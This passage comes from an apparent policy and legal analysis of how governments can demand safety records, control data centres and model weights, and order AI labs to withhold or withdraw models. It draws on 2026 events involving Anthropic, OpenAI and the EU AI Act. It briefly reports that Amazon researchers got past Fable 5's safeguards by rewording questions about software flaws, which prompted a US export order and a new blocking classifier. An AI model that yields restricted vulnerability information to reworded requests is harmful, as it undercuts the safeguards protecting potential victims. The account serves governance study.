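The Commission had no power to insist on access at that point. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that EU regulators depended on companies to volunteer it. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the spokesperson replied to such criticism by pointing to August, when the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. At the end of May, Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco to ask for the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

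Anthropic agreed in principle in early June to give ENISA access. On 10 September, five months after Anthropic's announcement, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week.

Even then, ENISA's access may have been limited. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which configuration of Mythos ENISA was testing, and a version with stronger safeguards could seem less dangerous than the one Anthropic's own staff use.

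The US government probably contributed to the delay, but it is hard to tell how much. Schaefer reports that in May, for security reasons, the government opposed wider access to Mythos. That does not show that Anthropic legally needed permission then, and it might have waited anyway to keep good relations with the White House. The legal position was clearer from 12 June, when the US directive barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. ENISA's staff are mostly citizens of EU countries, so Anthropic could not have given them the model without US permission while the directive applied. An Article 92 decision would not have removed the need for that permission.

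The AI Act's powers did not begin until 2 August, so they cannot have forced Anthropic to agree in June. But Anthropic knew they were coming and may have preferred to choose the terms itself. The Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. OpenAI's quick decision to grant access in September is also weak evidence of the law's effect, because OpenAI had already volunteered access in May.

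If Anthropic had refused in September, the Commission would also have had to show that Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 itself on the EU market, even though Anthropic had supplied it only to selected partners. Article 92 gives access to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so ENISA would have needed an appointment or some other arrangement to do the testing.

### When a subsidiary or a visitor gives access to the parent's files

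A regulator that can't compel the parent company may be able to get its documents from someone within the regulator's jurisdiction. This usually depends on whether the recipient of the demand has "control" of the documents, a term that courts interpret differently from country to country.

American judges tend to ask whether a local company can get the documents in practice. In a 1984 case in New York, the American subsidiary of British Aerospace said that the plaintiff should get aircraft manuals from the parent in Britain. The judge ordered the subsidiary to produce them, because it serviced the aircraft and could hardly do so without access to the manuals.

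English judges have been stricter. In *Lonrho v Shell* (1980), the House of Lords ruled that Shell and BP did not have to produce documents held by their subsidiaries in southern Africa, whose directors had refused to release them. If a parent company does not control its subsidiary's files just by owning it, a subsidiary has an even weaker claim to control its parent's files. More recent English rulings make an exception where one company has a standing arrangement that lets it freely inspect another's documents.

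EU judges have been willing to make local companies retrieve data from abroad. In 2024 the Commission searched the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' emails stored on servers in China. The subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand, but the court's president refused, partly because companies could otherwise avoid inspections by keeping their data outside the EU. This was only an interim ruling, and it concerned the mailboxes of the subsidiaries' own staff.

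Under any of these approaches, a lab's sales subsidiary in Dublin would probably have to produce the safety documents it uses to answer customers' questions, even if those documents are stored on a server in California. It probably wouldn't have to produce raw test logs that only the parent's researchers can open. A subsidiary that does research is a more useful target because its staff need wider access to do their jobs.

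A regulator may be able to question a visiting executive and take whatever they are carrying, but the visit doesn't usually give it power over the company's files at home. In November 2018, a House of Commons committee wanted internal Facebook emails and learned that Ted Kramer, an American software executive whose company was suing Facebook in California, had copies with him in London. A parliamentary officer went to his hotel, and Kramer handed over the documents after a warning about possible fines and imprisonment. The committee got the emails because they were on Kramer's laptop, and if he had left it in California, the committee would have had to persuade him to send for them.

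### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

The control test can make the location of documents almost irrelevant, as Microsoft found after a long dispute with the US government. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to provide the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin.

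Microsoft's staff in the United States could retrieve the emails without going to Ireland, so the government argued that the warrant only required an American company to act in America. Microsoft replied that the search would take place in Dublin, where Irish and EU law applied. Two lower-court judges sided with the government, but in July 2016 an appeal court held that Congress had not extended such warrants to data stored abroad.

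Congress settled the question in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

The CLOUD Act concerns data that providers hold for their users, and it didn't give the FTC a new way to get a lab's own safety records. The FTC has little need for one, because American courts already apply a control test similar to the Act's when they enforce subpoenas. An American lab therefore can't keep its test results from a valid US demand by moving them to a Dublin server that its San Francisco staff can still open.

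The CLOUD Act also allows the US government to make agreements that let foreign investigators send orders directly to American providers. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022. It covers serious crime, so British police could use it to get a suspect's chatbot conversations, but a regulator could not use it to get a lab's safety assessments.

### KBR, BMW and Volkswagen

Two British cases show how much a regulator's reach depends on the statute behind its demand. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering group, for suspected bribery, and wanted documents that the parent, KBR Inc., held in the United States. When KBR Inc.'s general counsel came to London for a meeting that July, an SFO official handed her a notice demanding them.

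In *KBR v Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the SFO's notice to KBR Inc., a foreign company that had never carried on business in Britain, was invalid. British courts presume that Parliament doesn't intend its laws to apply to foreigners abroad, and nothing in the SFO's statute clearly showed otherwise. Parliament had also created a separate system for requesting evidence from other governments, with safeguards that the SFO would have bypassed.

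The UK Supreme Court rejected a lower court's ruling that the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) could demand documents from a foreign company with a "sufficient connection" to Britain. The presence of the company's general counsel in London made no difference. The SFO can still require a British company to produce documents that it holds overseas.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did better against BMW and Volkswagen. In 2022, while investigating whether carmakers had colluded over recycling old vehicles, it demanded documents from the two German parent companies as well as their British subsidiaries. The parents refused, and the CMA fined BMW's parent. In February 2023 a judge ruled for the parents, relying largely on *KBR*.

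The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in January 2024. It reasoned that competition law is meant to cover agreements made abroad that affect Britain, and that the CMA could hardly investigate them without evidence from the companies involved. British competition law, like the EU's, can also treat a foreign parent and its British subsidiary as one undertaking. Parliament has since made explicit that the CMA can send such demands abroad. Both carmakers were among the ten that settled the case in April 2025.

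Both cases involved foreign parent companies with British subsidiaries. The difference was that the Court of Appeal found enough in the purpose and wording of competition law to overcome the presumption that British laws do not apply abroad.

### Applying the British cases to Gemini's test records

Suppose a British regulator wants records of safety tests that Google DeepMind staff in London ran on an unreleased Gemini model. It would first need a law that lets it demand them. The UK still has no frontier AI statute, and its AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand anything, so the regulator would have to use an older law on, for example, fraud, competition, consumer protection or personal data.

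If one of those laws did apply, the answer would depend on whom the regulator asked and whether its power resembled the SFO's or the CMA's.

| Recipient | Power like the SFO's | Power like the CMA's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Technologies Limited | Must produce records it holds, wherever they are | Must produce records it holds, wherever they are |
| Researchers in London | Must answer relevant questions | Must answer relevant questions |
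| Google LLC | Uncertain | Must produce records |
| Alphabet Inc. | Probably out of reach without US help | Must produce records if it is part of the undertaking under investigation |

DeepMind Technologies has no employees and may keep its records on Google LLC's computers, so it could argue that it does not hold them. That argument would be hard to sustain for records of tests that it sold to the rest of the group as its own research. The regulator could also question the researchers about which tests they ran and where the results are, which would be useful even if they had no authority to hand over the files.

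Google LLC has closer ties to Britain than KBR Inc. had, so it is unclear how a power like the SFO's would apply to it. British consumers contract with Google LLC directly, so the company would struggle to claim that it doesn't carry on business there. The Supreme Court did not have to decide how its ruling applies to such a company.

The CMA has the strongest powers, but it can't use them merely because a model might be dangerous. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement of competition law before it can use its ordinary competition powers. It has additional powers over companies it has designated under Britain's digital markets law, including the power to make them perform a test or demonstration. This testing power is probably the closest British equivalent to Article 92. The CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025 but left out the Gemini assistant for the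 time being.

Britain can therefore reach the people who ran the tests and at least one company involved in them, but none of its regulators can demand the records just to check whether the model is safe. A short statute could create that power, and *KBR* suggests that Parliament should state explicitly whether it covers foreign parent companies.

### US inspections of Chinese auditors

Sometimes a company is willing to open its files to a foreign regulator, but its government won't allow it. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and required it to inspect every firm that audits companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. For more than a decade, China refused to allow full inspections of auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. The auditors could not comply with the American law without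 breaking Chinese law.

For years the United States negotiated without much success, and Chinese companies continued to sell shares in New York. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the US audit oversight board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, worth more than $1 trillion in total, were at risk.

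In August 2022, the Chinese authorities signed an agreement to let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. More than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

The threat worked because it targeted companies that China's government wanted to protect. Fining the auditors would probably have achieved little, because they could not overrule their government. The EU could face a similar problem if the US government barred a lab from giving European testers access to a model. A fine would punish the lab for withholding access it could not lawfully give, whereas the prospect of American labs losing European customers might also influence the US government.

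The inspectors examined eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven, which shows why a regulator might insist on seeing the files.

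## What control over the place where model weights are stored gives a government

A regulator that can't compel a lab's parent company may still have some of the lab's computers in its country. How much that helps depends on what the computers do. A lab trains a model on one group of machines, keeps copies of the finished weights in storage, and runs the model on other machines to answer users. These machines and storage sites can be in different countries. For example, a lab might train a model in Texas, keep spare copies in Oregon and Ireland, and answer German users from Frankfurt.

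A government can, for instance, send inspectors into the building where the weights are stored or cut off its electricity. It can also give orders to the company that runs the machines, which is often a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft rather than the lab.

| Government action | Training machines | Stored copies of the weights | Machines that answer users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Reveals how many chips there are and how busy they are, but not always what the lab is training | Usually finds encrypted files | Reveals how much capacity the service uses |
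| Make the operator keep records | Customer, number of chips and dates of each run | Who copied the files, and when | Customers and volume of use |
| Cut the power | Stops the run until the lab can resume from its last saved version | Does little harm if the lab has other copies | Slows or stops the service |
| Seize the equipment | Takes away scarce chips | Takes one copy, which may be unreadable | Takes away capacity |
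| Order the operator to stop serving the lab | Ends the run at that site | Removes one storage site | Ends service from that site |

Record-keeping works best for training, because the customers are few and book large numbers of chips for long periods, so an operator can easily identify them. Requests to a finished model arrive in enormous numbers, many from other software, and checking their content intrudes on users' privacy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use. The technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use, but Ansari finds that they are reliable only if whoever runs the model cooperates. A regulator facing an uncooperative lab would therefore prefer the lab to rent its machines from another company, which has its own business in the country to protect and less reason to refuse.

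### Seizing weights and seizing capacity

Seizing a copy of the weights rarely hurts a lab, because copies are small and easy to make. The weights of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, according to *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), an English High Court copyright judgment. Frontier models are far larger, but a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take up only about a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy that abroad in under 15 minutes.

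Encryption further weakens the threat of seizure. Police who seize the drives can't read the weights without a key, which may be in another country. The machines normally have to decrypt the weights in memory to run the model, but that copy disappears when they lose power. A government that could read the weights would have a much stronger threat, because it could run the model itself or publish it. A lab therefore has good reason to keep its best models out of countries where it thinks this might happen.

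Computing capacity is harder to replace than a copy of the model weights. Suppose a lab has 100 units of capacity for answering users, with 20 in one host state, and 90 are busy at any time. If the host state shuts down those 20 units, the lab has only 80 left and must turn away a ninth of its business until it finds more chips, which could take months. If only 60 units were busy, the lab could move the work elsewhere within hours.

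Distance alone won't stop a lab from moving its computing to another country. A chatbot running in Virginia can answer someone in Frankfurt with about a tenth of a second of extra delay, which most people wouldn't notice. Local data centers matter more to banks, hospitals and ministries that have to keep their data in the country. A government that shuts one down may therefore hurt its own institutions first, and the lab can choose to ration users in that country before users elsewhere.

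A state that hosts a frontier training run has a lot of power over the lab until the run ends. The lab can save its progress and take it elsewhere, but few sites have enough connected chips to continue the run. Afterwards the lab can send the finished weights abroad, and the host's only leverage is the site's value for the next run.

### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can no longer control the model by controlling the developer's data centres. Stability AI released early versions of Stable Diffusion for anyone to download in August 2022. The High Court of Justice cites a press report from that October of more than 200,000 downloads. The model ran on an ordinary graphics card, so users needed nothing further from Stability. The company offered a later version, 1.6, only through its own service and never published the weights. A government that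 controlled the machines running that service could stop people from using version 1.6, but not the earlier versions.

Data centres still give a government some control over the largest published models. A terabyte of weights would fill the memory of about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people would rent machines to run such a model, and a government can order cloud providers in its territory not to host it. Ansari points out that users can retrain a model to remove its built-in safeguards, but controls applied by the platform that hosts it can stay in place. These controls don't affect a company that runs the model on its own servers, or people using smaller models at home.

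### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues found that data centres outside the United States often have American operators. In 2024 they used an AI search tool to look for data-centre projects in 193 countries, searched further where it found nothing clear, and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, with recorded investment of $360 billion.

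The study counts a company as an operator if it runs the site or provides cloud services there, but not if it only supplies money or hardware. Few projects disclose their computing power, so the study uses investment as a substitute.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | About 0% |
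| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The Chinese figures include sites in China. Chinese operators' projects outside China made up only 1% of investment, mostly in South Asia and in African countries such as Ghana and Zambia. American operators were common in Europe, the Americas and parts of the Middle East. Only five countries had both American and Chinese operators.

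Richardson and colleagues combine these figures with an industry estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the capacity elsewhere, the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the total. This figure is very rough, because it mixes capacity with investment and some of the projects may never open. American companies have about 75% of the investment with a known operator, and using that share instead would raise the result to nearly 90%. The study probably misses many Chinese sites, and including them would lower the result.

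The US government might not have full control over model weights that an American company stores abroad. Suppose Microsoft runs a data centre in Norway for a lab. The US government could order Microsoft to cut the lab off, and could use the CLOUD Act to demand data that Microsoft holds there. But it couldn't stop Norwegian police from entering the building. Norway could switch the machines off, but it couldn't make them run the lab's model if Microsoft's American staff had locked the system. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would probably have to negotiate such claims with the host country.

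### Copyright cases about where a model is

Lawmakers could tie a safety rule to where a lab trains, stores or runs a model. Copyright law already depends on location, and recent cases in London and Munich show some of the difficulties.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London for using its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Stability is an English company, but researchers from a German university had trained the first version remotely on Amazon servers outside the UK. Near the end of the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any of it took place in the UK.

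Getty also argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into Britain. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as an electronic copy in cloud storage, could count as an imported article. But she held that the weights were not a copy, because they had never stored Getty's photographs. Getty did win some narrow trademark points over images that carried its watermarks, and Stability's use of servers abroad did not prevent it from being liable on those points.

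Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point the judge thought could have "far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even a win might not give Getty much control over the model, because the weights enter Britain only when someone downloads them (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The web version runs on servers abroad, so Stability could perhaps keep offering it.

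A British safety rule limited to models trained in Britain would not have covered Stable Diffusion, even though an English company released it. A regulator might also fail, as Getty did, to prove where training happened, unless the law made the company disclose it. A rule on importing weights would cover downloads but not most frontier models, whose users never receive the weights.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI's Irish company and one of its American companies in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), records that OpenAI ran its models on servers in several European countries, including Germany. The judges found that two of the models had memorised the lyrics, and that this made the weights a copy. They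 ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in its chatbot's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. An appeal is pending.

Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order on storage as covering infrastructure in Germany, although the order itself doesn't state that limit. If Hogan Lovells is right, OpenAI could comply with the storage order by moving the models to another country, but it would still have to keep the lyrics out of answers to German users. If a safety rule covered only storage, a lab could escape it entirely by moving its servers.

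GEMA also won a case in July 2026 against Suno, an American company whose AI model generates music. Suno had trained the model and hosted its website in the United States. But an outside provider kept copies of the model on "edge servers", which respond faster because they are close to users. Some of these servers were in Germany. GEMA argued that Suno had accepted the risk of copies being stored there, even if it hadn't chosen the location. LG München I (2026) prohibited Suno from storing the songs in a model in Germany and from copying them in the United States to train a model.

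The first prohibition means that a contractor's routine copying can bring a developer under a country's rules. New York's RAISE Act could raise a similar question, since it covers models "operating" partly in the state. A lab in California might have to find out whether its cloud provider keeps a copy in New York. If a rule relied on storage alone, a lab could easily come under it by accident, then avoid it by having the copy moved.

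The second prohibition is much harder to enforce. If Suno violated it, GEMA would need either Suno assets that German courts can reach or help from a US court.

Courts in London and Munich disagree about whether model weights contain copies of the training data, but that matters less for safety regulation than for copyright, because lawmakers can regulate the weights directly, whatever they contain. The main duties in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 also don't depend on where a lab stores its weights.

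### Choosing another country's law for a data centre

Some host states agree to give up part of their power over a data centre. Estonia keeps backup copies of important government databases in Luxembourg so that the state can keep functioning after an invasion or a cyberattack. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg's officials may not search or seize equipment in this "data embassy", or enter it without Estonia's permission. The agreement protects Estonia's own data and systems, so a private lab could not claim the same protection for its weights. But if Estonia ran its own copy of a frontier model there, Luxembourg's AI inspectors would need Estonia's permission to enter.

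Saudi Arabia proposed to extend the idea to companies in its draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025. The draft describes three kinds of data centre:

- A private hub is for a foreign government's own use.
- In an extended hub, a company runs the site and a foreign country's law applies by agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' data under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi government has approved, and Saudi courts help that country's courts to enforce their orders.

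A virtual hub could give a foreign regulator more power than it usually has abroad. If Saudi Arabia approved French law for a hub in Riyadh, a French court could get Saudi help with an order about data stored there. The contract might determine whether that data includes model weights. Weights that a lab stores with a separate cloud provider look like customer data, but weights in a hub the lab runs itself do not, because the lab is not a customer. The Saudi government would still control the land and the electricity, and a foreign court would depend on it to provide the promised help.

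The home state can also set conditions before the weights leave. The US government tried this in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries were exempt. They could also store such weights in many other countries if the site met security standards, but not in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Published weights needed no licence, and foreign customers could still use a closed model over the internet.

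The rule depended on who held the weights as well as where they were. An American lab could have stored a model in a sufficiently secure building in Abu Dhabi, but an Emirati company would generally have needed a licence to store the same model there. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw it.

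The US government then relied more on conditions for particular buyers and sites. In November 2025 it allowed two Gulf companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to each buy advanced chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Both companies work with American labs. G42 agreed in 2025 to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle would operate, and Humain announced a 500-megawatt project with xAI.

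In theory, a host state can put strong pressure on OpenAI by threatening to shut down a site that large, since OpenAI would struggle to replace a gigawatt of capacity quickly. But the Emirati government wants the site to attract other customers, and a shutdown would frighten them. The US government could also refuse to license more chips, or order OpenAI and Oracle to remove the weights and stop running the site. Abu Dhabi would then lose OpenAI's models and the staff who ran them, but it would still have the chips, which could run any model with published weights.

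## Ordering a lab to withhold, change or withdraw a model

A government that can give orders to a lab's parent company can restrict a model without controlling the lab's computers. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two Anthropic models worldwide by sending the company a letter. The EU and its member states have narrower powers, and the effect of their orders often depends on app stores or on what the lab finds convenient.

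### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, tested Fable 5 after the launch. Its researchers found that they could get information about software flaws by rewording a question, and they took the finding to the White House, according to media reports summarised in Roytburg's *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026).

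The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic on 12 June and took effect immediately. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

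Americans could still lawfully use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. An IP address shows roughly where someone is but doesn't show their nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many requests also reach a model through other companies' software and automated agents. Anthropic would have needed those companies to check their users too.

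Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the need for it. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow workaround for Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same flaws without one. It sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On Sunday 14 June, dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability to find such flaws normal for any model that writes secure code. Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

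Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, after two weeks of what Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense daily talks. The letter allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The State of AI, citing Reuters, puts the number of partners at more than 100. Fable, the model for ordinary customers, remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, so Lutnick's treatment of Anthropic may have made a formal order to OpenAI unnecessary.

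The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique Amazon had found. It stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic made several promises too:

- Government evaluators will get earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.
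- It will quickly tell the government about serious ways around those safeguards.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

It is hard to tell which of these changes persuaded the government. Lutnick said publicly that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government probably wanted more than the new classifier. Users in every country got the changed version of Fable 19 days after losing the original.

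### The legal basis for the order

Lutnick cited two powers, which Mayer Brown describes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

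The department regularly sends "is informed" letters, mostly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It doesn't publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented, since the order covered every foreigner in the world.

The main legal objection is that using a model remotely is not an export. A customer in Toronto who uses Fable never receives its weights. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's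 sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

The bill is fairly weak evidence, because legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency already has. The old opinions are harder to dismiss. The department could distinguish them by arguing that a model's answer to a foreign user can contain something dangerous, such as working code for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter restricted all foreign use of the models, including requests to summarise a contract.

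The other objections concern the letter's scope and procedure. The rule on military intelligence services names specific countries, and Canada is not plausibly among them. Members of the House of Representatives wrote on 18 June to ask whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

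One customer, Legion LegalTech, took some of these arguments to court. It is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), it argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other laws.

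Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). So the judge never decided whether remote access to a model is an export, and the department can use the same theory again. Even a lab with a good case might settle, because it loses sales while it waits for a ruling.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

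Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had tried, with less success, to make Anthropic loosen its restrictions on military use. It wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that he threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Claude was both dangerous to national security and essential to it.

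Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and got opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. The government had already appealed her March order, according to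 a court brief by Anthropic (2026).

In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The second statute doesn't mention an adversary. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without a hostile motive (CCIA 2026, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*).

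CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that this could turn ordinary licence terms into security risks. Judge Karen Henderson similarly argued in dissent that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion by deception, and that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

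For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence contracts. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures, including Hegseth's ban on contractors, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but it still kept both restrictions. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and a lab can choose to lose even a very large customer. In June, by contrast, Anthropic's executives would have risked prosecution if they had kept the models on.

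Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so it remains unclear whether the US government can force a lab to supply a model without safeguards.

The California case also shows a practical limit on withdrawing a model. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. A lab ordered to withdraw a model could quickly close its own service, but it would need the customer's help to remove such a copy.

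### The attorneys general and OpenAI

American states can also influence whether a lab releases a model. OpenAI began as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charitable assets. OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025, which gave them a chance to set conditions. The main ones on safety were:

- On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only its mission and not shareholders' profits.
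- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can stop the company from releasing a model.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings as an observer but may not be one of its directors.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

The committee's power is worldwide in practice, because it applies to the company that decides on releases. But the attorneys general can't stop a release themselves under these conditions. If they thought a model the committee had approved was dangerous, they would probably have to show in court that OpenAI had broken one of its commitments. That could take months, and judges might be reluctant to second-guess the committee.

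This opportunity came from OpenAI's history as a charity. Anthropic and SpaceX have never held charitable assets in this way, so the attorneys general would need another legal route to get similar conditions from them.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's closest equivalent to Lutnick's letter is a request under Article 93 of the AI Act. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to do any of three things:

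1. Comply with its basic duties, such as preparing technical documents, having a copyright policy and appointing an EU representative.
2. Reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern.
3. Restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with its request, so the word "request" is misleading. But the process is slower than the American one. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the lab. If the lab offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. A lab normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, except in urgent cases. It can also ask the EU's courts to suspend or cancel the measure.

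In its inquiry into the summer 2026 incidents, the Commission was still some way from such a measure in early December.

Article 93 works best on models that are already on sale. The Act does not require approval before release, and the Commission may have no power over a model that has never been placed on the EU market. If the AI Office heard that a lab in San Francisco was about to release a dangerous model, it could warn the lab and prepare to act on the day of release. The US government can order a lab to withhold such a model if its export-control theory is correct.

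A lab can withdraw a model from the EU by refusing requests that come from there. Ordering a lab to reduce a risk is more complicated, because some changes are hard to confine to one region. A lab can filter a chatbot's answers for European users alone. But if the Commission decides that a lab protects its weights too poorly against theft, and the lab keeps them in Oregon, any improvement will apply to the model worldwide.

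### Google v CNIL and worldwide orders

In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered how far a European order should reach. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. In 2015 France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed them only from its European versions. It later offered to hide them on its other versions too, but only from people searching in the requester's home country. The CNIL fined it €100,000.

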